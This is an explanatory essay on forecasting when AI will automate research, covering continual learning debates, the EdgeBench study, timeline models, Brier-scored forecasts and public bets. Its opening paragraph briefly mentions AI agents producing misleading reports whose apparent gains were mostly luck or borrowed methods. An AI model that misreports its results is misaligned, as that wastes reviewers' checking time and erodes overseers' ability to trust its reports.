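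For a verifiable task, the checking time c is close to zero, so a lab can run thousands of agents and keep whatever works. For open-ended research, c can be large, and misleading reports increase it. Owen and Bye had to examine each claim in InnovationEval to learn that the apparent gains were mostly luck or borrowed methods. Honest reporting may therefore speed up research almost as much as a higher success rate would. In the example with 30 hours of checking, cutting c to 15 hours helps exactly as much as doubling the agent's success rate.

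The growth in Anthropic's code is harder to interpret. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, whose colleagues don't all agree with him, points out that if coding had taken only about half of people's time and other work were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could at most double the number of projects and the amount of code. An eightfold increase would require coding to have taken at least seven eighths of the time. Either AI has sped up some of the other work too, or engineers now write more code for each useful result. A reader of Kwa's analysis reported something like the second explanation, saying that faster coding let people test more product ideas but that they found good ones about as often as before.

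The pace of progress can double, at least on well-specified tasks, while agents still fail at open-ended projects, and this seems to have happened at Anthropic. A much larger speedup is less certain. By Amdahl's law, research can go ten times as fast only if the work that stays slow is less than a tenth of the original total. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research, and METR's estimate can't settle this because it measures improvement on well-specified tasks. METR's index would show progress doubling if models got better at those tasks twice as fast, even if their ability to judge a doubtful result improved at the old rate.

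## Third point of disagreement: whether "cannot learn continually" can be tested

A supervisor who told the TabPFN agent to use real data would probably have to say so again on the next project. A human assistant would remember, and after a few months would need much less advice. Current models don't improve this way, because training sets a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and using the model doesn't change them. Some skeptics conclude that AI can't automate research until it can learn continually. That conclusion combines two claims, that models can't learn continually and that automating research requires it. People also use "continual learning" to mean at least four different things.

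### Patel's argument

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) reported spending perhaps a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy transcripts, find clips worth posting and help him write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. He argued that a person who starts at that level gets better, and that his human editors had become very good by noticing many small things about what his audience liked. He had no way to get a model to do the same.

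He compared writing better prompts to teaching the saxophone by giving each student only one try. When a student fails, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Reinforcement learning does change the model, but he thought that building practice tasks for every small part of an editor's job was nothing like how people learn.

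Patel granted that models learn within a session. When he rejected a bad paragraph and showed the model his own version, its next suggestions were often good, but the improvement did not last beyond the session. He guessed that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

Mowshowitz thought that Patel had given up too early. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he argued that if a few paragraphs of Patel's writing were enough to make the model useful, Patel could start every session with a collection of such paragraphs. Patel had also complained that Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement he had worked out with it, because the session's summary had left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggested writing the reason in a code comment, as programmers do for each other.

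Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in a comment on Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning could work the same way, but models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example. He considers these differences of degree and says models are improving at both. If he is right, a yes-or-no claim like "AI can't learn on the job" is the wrong kind of claim to test, because models' rate of learning will rise over time.

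### The dated forecasts

Patel attached dates to his argument, and other people have given dates for much the same ability.

| Who and when | What AI will do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | Do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing invoices | 50% by 2028 |
| Patel, June 2025 | Learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 50% by 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, 2025 | Learn flexibly on the job | 50% by the end of 2028 |
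| Patel, December 2025 | Appear in a lab's release under the name "continual learning" | Probably in 2026 |
| Patel, December 2025 | Learn continually at a human level | Perhaps 5 to 10 more years |
| Amodei, February 2026 | Match a video editor who has six months' experience with Patel | 50% within one to three years |

The December forecasts come from the Dwarkesh Podcast essay in which Patel also defended revising his definition of AGI. They protect him from one charge of goalpost-moving. If a lab announces continual learning and he answers that it isn't the real thing, he can point out that he said so beforehand. He had already written in June that a "broken early version" would come first. He had also said that, with the real thing, an AI video editor would after six months understand his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a person would.

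But the December forecasts are also harder to refute. Labs name their own products and could call almost any memory feature continual learning, so the forecast for 2026 was safe. In the longer forecast, Patel wrote only "may", and he compared the path to that of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the text in front of it. In his view, GPT-3 showed in 2020 how powerful in-context learning was, yet nobody has "solved" it since. By that standard, continual learning might never count as solved either, and he could call every release partial progress.

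The video editor example makes the claim testable again. In *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026), Amodei predicted when Patel would have no preference between a human editor and an AI after each had worked for him for six months. Amodei's hunch, at even odds, was that this would happen in one to three years, and he was at least 95% confident that it would happen within ten. Optimists and skeptics rarely give odds on the same test. A weakness of this one is that Patel is the only judge.

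The result would also be weak evidence about which forecast was better. If Patel's 50% by the end of 2032 means an equal chance of success each year, his forecast implies about a 29% chance that AI passes by February 2029, when Amodei's three years run out. A pass by then would be 1.7 times as likely on Amodei's forecast as on Patel's (0.50/0.29), and a failure would be 1.4 times as likely on Patel's as on Amodei's (0.71/0.50).

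Patel chose 2032 by reasoning that seven years is a long time, since GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier. He did not derive the year from a trend. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that the inability to learn continually looked like a limitation that holds until someone discovers a trick, as happened when reinforcement learning taught models to reason step by step. That is a good reason for wide uncertainty in both directions. Mowshowitz said he was inclined to bet against Patel on both the taxes and continual learning.

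Patel has since changed his dates. His newer forecast of superintelligence by 2030 is hard to reconcile with his earlier estimate of an even chance that AI still can't learn an office job in 2032.

### Four things the phrase can mean

Much of the disagreement about whether continual learning is close comes from people having different methods in mind, each with its own standard of success.

| Method | What carries the experience | What would count as success |
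|---|---|---|
| Long context | The text the model can take into account at once | With six months of records in view, the model works as well as a colleague who was there |
| Notes between sessions | Files that the next session reads | A fresh copy with the notes works as well as the copy that wrote them |
| Weight updates | The model itself | The model does new work better than an unchanged copy with the same notes, and old work no worse |
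| Pooling | A shared model that draws on many copies | A copy in an unfamiliar workplace does better because of what other copies learned elsewhere |

Amodei thinks long context may be most of what is needed. He told Patel that a million tokens is days or weeks of human reading, and that learning from context is like human learning on the job but a little weaker and shorter-term. If a job involves 30,000 tokens of relevant text a day, a million tokens covers 33 working days, and six months would take nearly four million. Amodei calls longer contexts an engineering problem. Patel objected that context windows had hardly grown in about two years and that people reported worse performance when models used very long ones. To succeed, the model must therefore fit the text in its context and make good use of what it read in the first month.

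The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes that agents might seem to learn on the job, without any change to their weights, by combining long contexts with good summaries and detailed documentation. Patel thinks this will not be enough. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), he repeated the saxophone example and argued that AI can't do whole jobs as competently as people if it has to rely on text files from one session to the next.

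The saxophone example favors Patel's argument because playing the instrument is a physical skill that is hard to put into words, and his imaginary students are beginners. A model that reads notes about a research project already knows a great deal about research. But an experienced researcher's sense that a result looks wrong may be as hard to write down as how to hold one's lips. The test in the table would show how much the notes leave out. If the copy that did the work keeps outperforming a fresh copy with its notes, Patel is right about that kind of work.

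Machine-learning researchers used the term "continual learning" for weight updates long before the current debate. They want a model to learn something new without losing what it learned before. Models tend to do this badly, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) reports a recent example from Bosch, where a model that predicts when machines need maintenance had to handle 25 product configurations introduced over five years. Continual-learning methods lowered cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary retraining on the new data. AI can therefore learn continually in this older sense, at least on a narrow task. The Bosch system still doesn't learn like an employee, so a skeptic needs to say which sense is meant.

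Large language models are harder to update. *Prosaic Continual Learning* says that updating them during use tends either to cause catastrophic forgetting or to allow only very small changes because one day's work supplies so little useful data. One workaround, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, and says it works for small updates but not larger ones.

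Updating the weights separately for each customer also makes the model more expensive to run. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its chips efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 sequences of text at once. A single customer with a private version of the weights might pay over a hundred times as much for the same computation. The extra cost is much smaller for an AI lab, which could have thousands of agents working on its own research with one shared set of updated weights. A lab might therefore have useful continual learning internally while its customers see little of it.

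AI could overtake people if copies of a model can merge what they learn, which a firm's employees can't do. Patel wrote in 2025 that one AI could in effect learn every job in the world this way. He now thinks that merging many separately updated versions may be technically harder than updating one user's version. Merging also creates a security problem, since a malicious user could teach the shared model something harmful.

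Labs could approach pooling gradually by retraining more often. In his reply to Patel, also at Dwarkesh Podcast, Kokotajlo described the path in *AI 2027*, in which a lab adds a round of training on recent work every week and eventually every day. Separate training runs don't count as continual learning by a strict definition, but if each day's model has learned from the previous day's work, few employers will care about the definition, and skeptics who insist on it will no longer be able to use it to predict anything.

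### What appeared in 2026

Several groups worked on the problem under this name in 2026. The startup Trajectory, whose founders came from Google DeepMind, Apple, OpenAI and Meta, set out to help companies improve AI products by training on what users do. *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup*, a news report, mentions some recent breakthroughs but says that technology companies had generally struggled to make products that learn from their mistakes in real time. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn constantly from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

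A founder's confidence is weak evidence, and the academic work is more cautious. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington and colleagues (2026) examine where existing methods succeed and fail, hoping to guide better ones. In August, Patel was still writing about continual learning as a future development. His forecast of a release in 2026 is hard to score because he didn't say whether a startup's product or a better memory feature would count.

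### EdgeBench

The most detailed evidence on how agents improve with experience comes from *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026), a study by ByteDance's AI research group. It tested agents on 134 tasks in science, software, optimization, office work, mathematics and games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task, and each agent had at least 12. The agents could run unlimited tests of their own and could submit work to a hidden judge, which returned scores or comments.

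In one task, an agent had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves from the detectors' data. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and only 27 of them improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, mostly in a few jumps, such as when the agent discovered that its estimate of the masses involved was limiting its score.

Single runs are irregular like this, but the average over all the tasks follows a smooth curve:

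S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here S(t) is the best score reached after t hours, S_max is the agent's ceiling, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of S_max, and β is how sharply the score rises. The curve has the same shape as METR's formula for time horizons, except that the score rises with working time. For an agent with a ceiling of 60, a halfway time of one hour and a β of 1, the formula gives 30 points after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and about 55 after 12.

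ByteDance Seed explains the shape by supposing that each solved part of a task helps solve the rest. Progress is slow at first because little is solved, fastest in the middle, and slow at the end because little is left. This pattern appears when time is measured in doublings, because harder parts require searching through many more possibilities.

The fit is close (R² of at least 0.997 for each of the five models), and a curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest to within about a point. Some smooth rising curve was bound to fit well, because a best score can never fall and averaging 134 of them removes most of the irregularity. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points against 0.39. The fit is useful as evidence that an agent's average progress is predictable, but it doesn't show that this particular formula is a law of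 learning.

To measure learning speed, ByteDance Seed chose 18 tasks on which different models made similarly poor first attempts, averaging about 7 points, and recorded how much each model gained in two hours. The gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the trend among the leading models was a doubling about every three months. A larger share of the newer models' submissions were improvements, so their larger gains didn't come simply from submitting more often.

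However, two models whose first attempts are equally good may not know the same amount of physics. The one that knows more may make better use of the judge's comments, so part of its gain may reflect what it already knew. The trend also can't last long, because the maximum score is 100.

### Why a skeptic can say this is not continual learning

EdgeBench measures improvement within a single task. The model's weights don't change, and when the run ends, nothing the agent found out carries over to the next task. Patel had already accepted in June 2025 that models learn within a session, so he can dismiss EdgeBench as a test of his claim without moving the goalposts. He should still be impressed by how fast the ability he conceded is growing.

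The learning curve also looks unlike an employee's. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models, averaged 39.0 points after two hours and 51.3 after 12, and gained only 0.4 in the last two hours. Patel would worry about an editor who learned most of what he would ever learn in his first two days. But a single task has less to teach than a job does, so a flat curve after 12 hours can't show what would happen over six months of varied work.

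Two further experiments come closer to the question. In the first, Opus 4.8 spent 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or in six separate two-hour attempts with everything erased in between. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, while the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1. ByteDance Seed concludes that agents learn from experience rather than getting lucky over many tries. Luck is a poor explanation, but some work takes more than two hours, and erasing it partway would lower the score even if the agent remembered what it had learned. Letting the fresh attempts read notes from the earlier ones would have separated the effect of learning from the effect of losing unfinished work.

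The second experiment gave Opus 4.8 a context of either 200,000 or a million tokens, with the same files and software. The longer context added 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after 12. This supports Amodei's view that longer contexts help, even when agents can also keep notes. But the advantage shrank slightly as experience accumulated, when it should have grown if the longer context helped mainly by letting the agent remember more of that experience.

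A direct test would give an agent a long series of related tasks and compare its performance on the tenth task with that of an agent that hadn't done the first nine. Continual Learning Bench uses controlled sequences of this kind, but it is small and its tasks are short.

### Whether AI research needs continual learning

Even if skeptics are right that models lack continual learning, they may be wrong that research needs it. Amodei argued that programming doesn't need it. He said that unfamiliarity with a company's code was not among the top complaints about Claude Code, because the model reads in minutes what would take a new employee months to absorb. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code itself serves as a memory, which few other jobs have.

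This answer is better for video editing than for AI research. A lab's knowledge is mostly in code, experiment logs, papers and messages, and the lab could require agents to write down every failed experiment and why it failed. But it can't easily record the judgment a senior researcher builds up over hundreds of projects. If that judgment matters and only experience can produce it, continual learning and research taste are partly the same bottleneck. A skeptic who counts them as two would then be overstating how many obstacles remain.

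Forgetting that only slows an agent down doesn't prevent research from being automated. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person but spends half of every session rereading notes is still five times as fast. In the shadow evaluations, the agent that lost its context more often wrote a paper about as bad as the other's. Poor memory doesn't seem to have been their main problem, though two agents working on different questions provide very little evidence.

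Greenblatt expects labs to automate AI research fully before any model learns as efficiently from experience as the best people do. Models can compensate with enormous amounts of practice, and a lab needs to teach a skill only once to give it to every copy. He estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would amount to more than 300 lifetimes of experience. A model that learned from it as efficiently as a person would be far beyond any human expert. If so, a skeptic who says that research automation requires human-level learning is demanding something closer to superintelligence than to a competent researcher.

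Kokotajlo expects AI to become superhuman at coding before it can learn continually. That would speed up research on algorithms, so a method for flexible learning that might otherwise have arrived in 2032 would arrive within months. On this view, automated researchers would invent continual learning, so its absence today is no reason to expect a delay.

Patel gave two answers to this in December 2025. He compared the plan to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale but will make it up in volume, because the plan relies on a million copies of a researcher who can't learn as well as a child to solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He also thought the labs' behavior showed that they didn't expect models to learn on the job soon. They were paying to train models to use browsers and make slides, skills that aren't needed to automate an AI researcher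 and that models could pick up for themselves if they were soon going to learn on the job.

The first answer assumes that researchers can't work out how to build an ability they lack. That isn't generally true, since people who are slow at arithmetic designed computers. The argument would be good if poor learning also made models poor at research, but that is the claim in dispute. The second answer is weak evidence because labs have customers who will pay now for a model that makes slides. Amodei gave Patel another explanation, that training on many different tasks is meant to produce general ability, much as training on the whole internet did for earlier models.

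In November 2026 Patel still said that models lack basic learning abilities, although he no longer expected this to hold back AI research. The two positions are consistent, but he had given up the claim that made his argument relevant to AI research.

The claim that research needs continual learning is the easier of the two to refute, at least in principle. A lab would refute it by automating its research with models whose weights stay the same between training runs. Anthropic's faster progress on well-specified tasks already shows that a lab can gain a lot from models that learn poorly on the job, but people still carry much of the experience from one project to the next. If agents come to do this using only long contexts and good notes, a skeptic could reply that the notes were continual learning all along. Patel can't make that reply, because he wrote in August 2026 that notes would not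 be enough for whole jobs.

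## What a testable bottleneck forecast contains

A skeptic and an optimist could agree today on whether an AI that relies on good notes will count as learning continually, before any lab has used such a system to automate its research. They could also agree on what will count as taste and as open-ended research. Many quarrels over goalposts concern definitions that the parties could have settled when they made their claims.

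The table lists eight parts of a forecast that can be settled in this way, using an invented example: by the end of 2027, original authors will rate agents' papers acceptable in at most 2 of 20 shadow evaluations. (These are the tests in which a paper's authors grade an agent's attempt at their question.)

| Part | In the example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Answering an open research question without help | People argue afterwards about what the skeptic meant |
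| Measure | The overall score from the paper's authors | Each side picks the evidence that suits it |
| Threshold | At most 2 of 20 papers acceptable | Nobody knows whether one good paper refutes the skeptic |
| Date | The end of 2027 | "Not yet" can never be wrong |
| Probability | The skeptic gives it 75% | Nobody can tell a bad forecast from bad luck |
| Rival forecast | The optimist gives it 20% | The skeptic gets credit for predicting what everyone expected |
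| Neutral judge | A panel that both sides approve | The loser blames the grader |
| Concession | What each side will give up if it loses | The loser says the test never mattered |

The ability being forecast has to matter for the larger claim about automated research. *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* defines milestones as specific abilities on the path from today's AI to AGI. If a skeptic's forecast is about an ability that isn't on the path to automated research, the result won't help settle the larger claim, however well the forecast is written.

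The parties to the example forecast also have to define "acceptable", which could mean at least 4 on the six-point scale on which the first two papers got 2 and 1. They have to agree on which agents count, because if only public models do, the skeptic could win while a lab was automating its research with a private one. They need a rule for choosing the 20 papers, since either side could otherwise win by picking easy or hard questions. They also need to agree on what happens if nobody has completed 20 evaluations by the deadline, since Kirgis and colleagues had covered only two papers by August 2026.

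A threshold of 2 in 20 is also hard to interpret without a human comparison. Kirgis and colleagues report that if the NeurIPS conference reran its reviewing, it would reject about half the papers it had accepted. Good researchers would therefore fail some of these evaluations too. The parties could give a few human teams the same questions, budget and six-day limit, and mix their papers with the agents' so the graders don't know which is which.

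People should write down their concessions before they know who will have to make them. In the example, the optimist might agree that if she loses, she will stop citing scores on verifiable tasks as evidence that agents can nearly do open-ended research. The skeptic might agree that if she loses, she will stop calling open-ended research the main obstacle and move her date for full automation earlier by a stated number of years.

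*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that government planners reconsider their longer timelines if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, which is already about halfway to the second threshold. Planners who adopt that threshold should decide soon whether work that AI leads under human supervision counts as automated.

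### Scoring the example

A common way to grade probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. The skeptic gave the prediction 75% and the optimist gave it 20%, so they score as follows.

| Result | Skeptic | Optimist | How far it should move an observer |
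|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2 papers acceptable | 0.0625 | 0.64 | 3.75 to 1 toward the skeptic |
| 3 or more acceptable | 0.5625 | 0.04 | 3.2 to 1 toward the optimist |

The Brier score rewards honesty with a lower expected score, which is better. If the skeptic believes an outcome is 75% likely and says so, her expected score is 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625, or about 0.19. If she exaggerates and says 100%, it is 0.25.

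The last column gives the ratio of the probabilities the two people assigned to each result. The skeptic gave the first result 0.75 and the optimist gave it 0.20, a ratio of 3.75. The optimist gave the other result 0.80 and the skeptic gave it 0.25, a ratio of 3.2. An observer who started out undecided should end up about 79% confident in the skeptic's view after the first result, or 76% confident in the optimist's after the other. Bringing that observer above 95% would take three independent tests of this strength that all favored the same view.

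The skeptic and the optimist also disagree less than they might think. If each paper has an independent 9% chance of being acceptable, the chance of at most 2 successes in 20 is 73%, close to the skeptic's figure. If each has a 20% chance, that chance falls to 21%, close to the optimist's. The optimist may therefore expect agents to fail at four projects out of five. Someone who was sure that agents would succeed half the time should put the chance of at most 2 successes at about 0.02%, and would do better to propose a higher threshold, such as 10 of 20.

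### Adding a forecast of research speed

If agents pass the test but the labs progress no faster, the skeptic will say that writing papers was never the real obstacle, and the argument about goalposts will start again. To prevent this, both people can also forecast the effect on research. For example, they could predict whether, by the end of 2028, an outside evaluator with access to a leading lab will estimate that the lab is progressing at least three times as fast as in 2025.

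Suppose the skeptic gives this a 10% chance if the agents fail the test and 40% if they pass, while the optimist gives it 50% and 80%. Each person can then multiply these by their forecasts for the test to get a probability for each of the four combinations.

| Acceptable papers | Research speed | Skeptic | Optimist | How far it should move an observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2 | Less than 3x | 67.5% | 10% | 6.8 to 1 toward the skeptic |
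| At most 2 | 3x or more | 7.5% | 10% | 1.3 to 1 toward the optimist |
| 3 or more | Less than 3x | 15% | 16% | 1.1 to 1 toward the optimist |
| 3 or more | 3x or more | 10% | 64% | 6.4 to 1 toward the optimist |

If agents fail the test and research still triples in speed, the skeptic was right about the agents, but research could speed up that much without this ability. If agents pass and research does not triple in speed, the ability was not enough. Either result should barely change an observer's view of the dispute, so neither person can claim victory for the half they got right.

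The parties should define the measure of speed as carefully as the test. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true speedup were 1.3 or 3 instead of 2, so the parties should agree beforehand that the evaluator's central estimate will settle the forecast. They should also choose a measure that covers more than well-specified tasks, because the skeptic would have good reason to reject a narrower one.

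### A bottleneck as a number in a timeline model

People who build quantitative models of AI progress have to turn each bottleneck into a number. In the AI Futures Model, a simulation by Kokotajlo, Lifland and two colleagues, the speed of progress after AI has fully automated coding depends heavily on how quickly research taste improves as AI systems become more capable.

Jaffe and Sherburn got this number from TasteVal, their test of experiment design. They measured general capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Under Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026, taste doubles about every 8 points. On TasteVal, it has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. They put the faster rate into the model and ran it 10,000 times.

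| Output | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

In a taste-only singularity, better taste alone is enough to make each doubling of AI's boost to research speed take less time than the last. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. TasteVal's trend moves its median arrival, the date by which it has appeared in half of the simulations, from mid-2030 to late 2028.

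A modest change in the rate can have such a large effect because taste has to outpace the growing difficulty of research. Suppose the research needed to gain one more point doubles every 6 points. After 24 points, the next point takes 16 times as much research. If taste doubles every 8 points, it has grown only eightfold by then, so a point takes twice as long as it did at the start. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, it has grown about 37-fold, and a point takes less than half as long.

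Jaffe and Sherburn call their result a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. They assume that the recent trend continues and that taste improves as quickly in frontier research, which uses huge numbers of chips, as in their single-chip tasks. They also assume that the parts of taste they did not measure, such as choosing problems, improve as quickly as the parts they did.

Skeptics reject the assumption about problem choice, and they can use the model to calculate how much this matters. Suppose that overall taste is the geometric mean of skill at experiments and skill at choosing problems, so that both count equally. If problem choice does not improve at all, overall taste doubles every 9.2 points, which is slower than Kokotajlo assumed. A skeptic could therefore accept all of TasteVal's measurements and still argue for a later date than his, but she would need to forecast how fast models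 will get better at choosing problems.

TasteVal's rate is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes the 8 points in Kokotajlo's settings. Before December 2025, taste had doubled only every 15.7 points, and making the same substitution with that rate would have pushed the model toward later dates.

Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their trend to an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, progress in algorithms sustains itself if each extra point of capability raises research effort by more than about 17%. Cunningham's team had estimated about 9%, without counting taste. Adding taste raises the total above the threshold for most of the values the team considered, but only if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, progress can't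 sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The result therefore assumes the full automation that skeptics doubt, and provides little evidence about how a lab would achieve it.

### Bets between skeptics and optimists

The bet between Marcus and Brundage on ten tasks by the end of 2027 has more of the eight parts than most public predictions. The two will agree on a panel of judges, who may take months to decide. Using a completely separate system for each of the ten tasks doesn't count. AI gets credit for a task that nobody has attempted if a system could have done it with about a million dollars of computing power and ten person-weeks of work. This prevents Marcus from winning just because a task has no commercial value.

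The probabilities are harder to recover. Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if AI does fewer than eight of the tasks, and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if it does eight or more. Brundage breaks even if AI's chance of doing eight is 20,000/22,000, or 91%, so he presumably thought it was at least that high. Marcus only had to think it was below 91%, and a note in the terms warns readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. At that confidence or higher, Brundage's Brier score will be at least 0.83 if he loses, but nobody can calculate a score for Marcus. Brundage's forecast is better compared with that of the Metaculus forecasters, who gave him a 17% chance of winning in January 2025.

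Marcus and Brundage agreed on what eight successes would show, but not on what Brundage should concede if AI does fewer, and seven successes would count the same as none. The bet remains open, with about a year to go. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about AI research automation, since only one of the tasks, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, is much like research.

Daniel Litt, the mathematician whose concerns led to the footnote on proofs in that bet, made a simpler one in March 2025. According to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to autonomously write mathematics papers as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost similar to that of human experts. He gave 3-to-1 odds, which implies at least 75% confidence, but by February 2026 he expected to lose.

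Litt judges the bet himself, which is normally a serious defect, but he conceded almost four years early that he will probably lose. His bet also covers more of a researcher's job than most benchmarks do, because an AI that writes one of the year's best papers on its own has to find a question worth answering as well as the answer.

Tamay Besiroglu, who took the other side of Litt's bet, had once bet on the skeptics' side. In 2022 he and Matthew Barnett published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which listed tasks for AI with written criteria for each. One task was to score above 80% in every subject of a broad academic test. Another was for a robot to wash dishes and put them away in no more than 120% of the time a person takes. They would win if AI achieved at most one item on the list by the end of 2025. On the page for the Manifold prediction market *Will Matthew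 and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of them acknowledged that they would probably lose. Because the criteria were exact, they could easily see the loss coming and would have struggled to explain it away.

### Indicator lists

A forecaster can publish a list of indicators without finding someone to bet against. Around the start of 2025, Steve Newman, later a coauthor of the shadow evaluations, described a slow and a fast path to AGI in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* On the slow path, AI only doubles the speed of the labs' search for new ideas, and the world is not drastically different in 2035. On the fast path, AI that can replace people in more than 95% of economic activity might arrive around the end of 2028 at the earliest. If the world was on the fast path, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on nearly all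 of them in 2026.

Some indicators clearly favor the fast path. Companies have kept spending more on data centers, and models have reached 94% on FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks Newman named. Others depend on who is judging. Newman thought the fast path would need at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, preferably including one that allowed continual learning, but he didn't say who would decide which breakthroughs qualify. An optimist could cite agents that work for days, and a skeptic could object that they still forget everything afterwards.

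Newman thought the speedup of AI research itself was the most important question, but doubted that people outside the labs would be able to see it. METR's access to Anthropic has partly solved this problem. *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* suggests watching how long frontier training runs take. This is much more definite than a breakthrough, but outsiders still depend on companies to disclose it.

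Adding a probability, a deadline and a way to decide the outcome can turn an indicator into a forecast. *AI and Its Consequences* gives a 90% chance that by the end of March 2027 AI agents will succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take people eight hours or more. It says the outcome should be decided by METR's evaluations or other public ones. METR's central estimate passed eight hours in February 2026, so the forecast seems to have come true more than a year early. A skeptic who had published a 30% chance for the same statement would now have a Brier score of 0.49.

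Ajeya Cotra made her predictions for 2026 in pairs. In each of five areas, including mathematics and video games, she chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. The easier gaming task was to play Pokémon, or something about as difficult, as well as a typical ten-year-old. If AI managed only the easier task, progress would be close to what she expected, and if it managed both, progress would be faster. A pair of tasks is more informative than a single threshold, which can't distinguish a narrow pass from an easy one.

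*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed all ten predictions in August, using the AI models Fable and Sol for much of the scoring. AI scoring saves a lot of time but is unlikely to satisfy people who doubt that AI can judge research.

### Surveys and adversarial collaboration

Surveys collect far more opinions than bets do, and the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys both AI experts and superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The question has a fairly clear threshold, but the two groups gave almost the same answer, so the result will not show which of them forecasts better. If they are right, the result will also come decades too late to guide decisions about AI. Short-term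 questions are more useful, and Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most on those.

Answers to questions about the distant future also depend on the wording. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task. The median for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to use the machines, was 2116. Rewording a question about the same milestone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. A skeptic and an optimist who report different dates may therefore have answered different questions. Sarma and colleagues add that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes for anyone to say with much confidence whose dates to trust.

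In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together. The Forecasting Research Institute organized one about AI risk and published the results in 2024. The 22 participants were split into two groups, one that put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20% and one that put it at about 0.1%. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds. Neither group changed its estimate much during the project, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

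That result is discouraging, but a dispute about AI research automation should be easier to test. The participants disagreed about the rest of the century, and an event before 2030 could provide only limited evidence about that. Testing whether agents can carry out a research project in 2027 would provide direct evidence about whether they will automate research by 2028 or 2030. Optimists could start by accepting the invitation from Kirgis and colleagues to help run future shadow evaluations.

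### OpenAI's dated goals

Optimists' promises should have the same parts. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced two goals for automating research. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes him as saying it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. The goals have dates, but "plausible" could mean a probability of 20% or 80%, so missing the September 2026 date would not have proved Altman wrong.

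OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had met the first goal, an automated research intern. According to the definition in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, such an intern can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had both written the definition and judged whether its own work met it.

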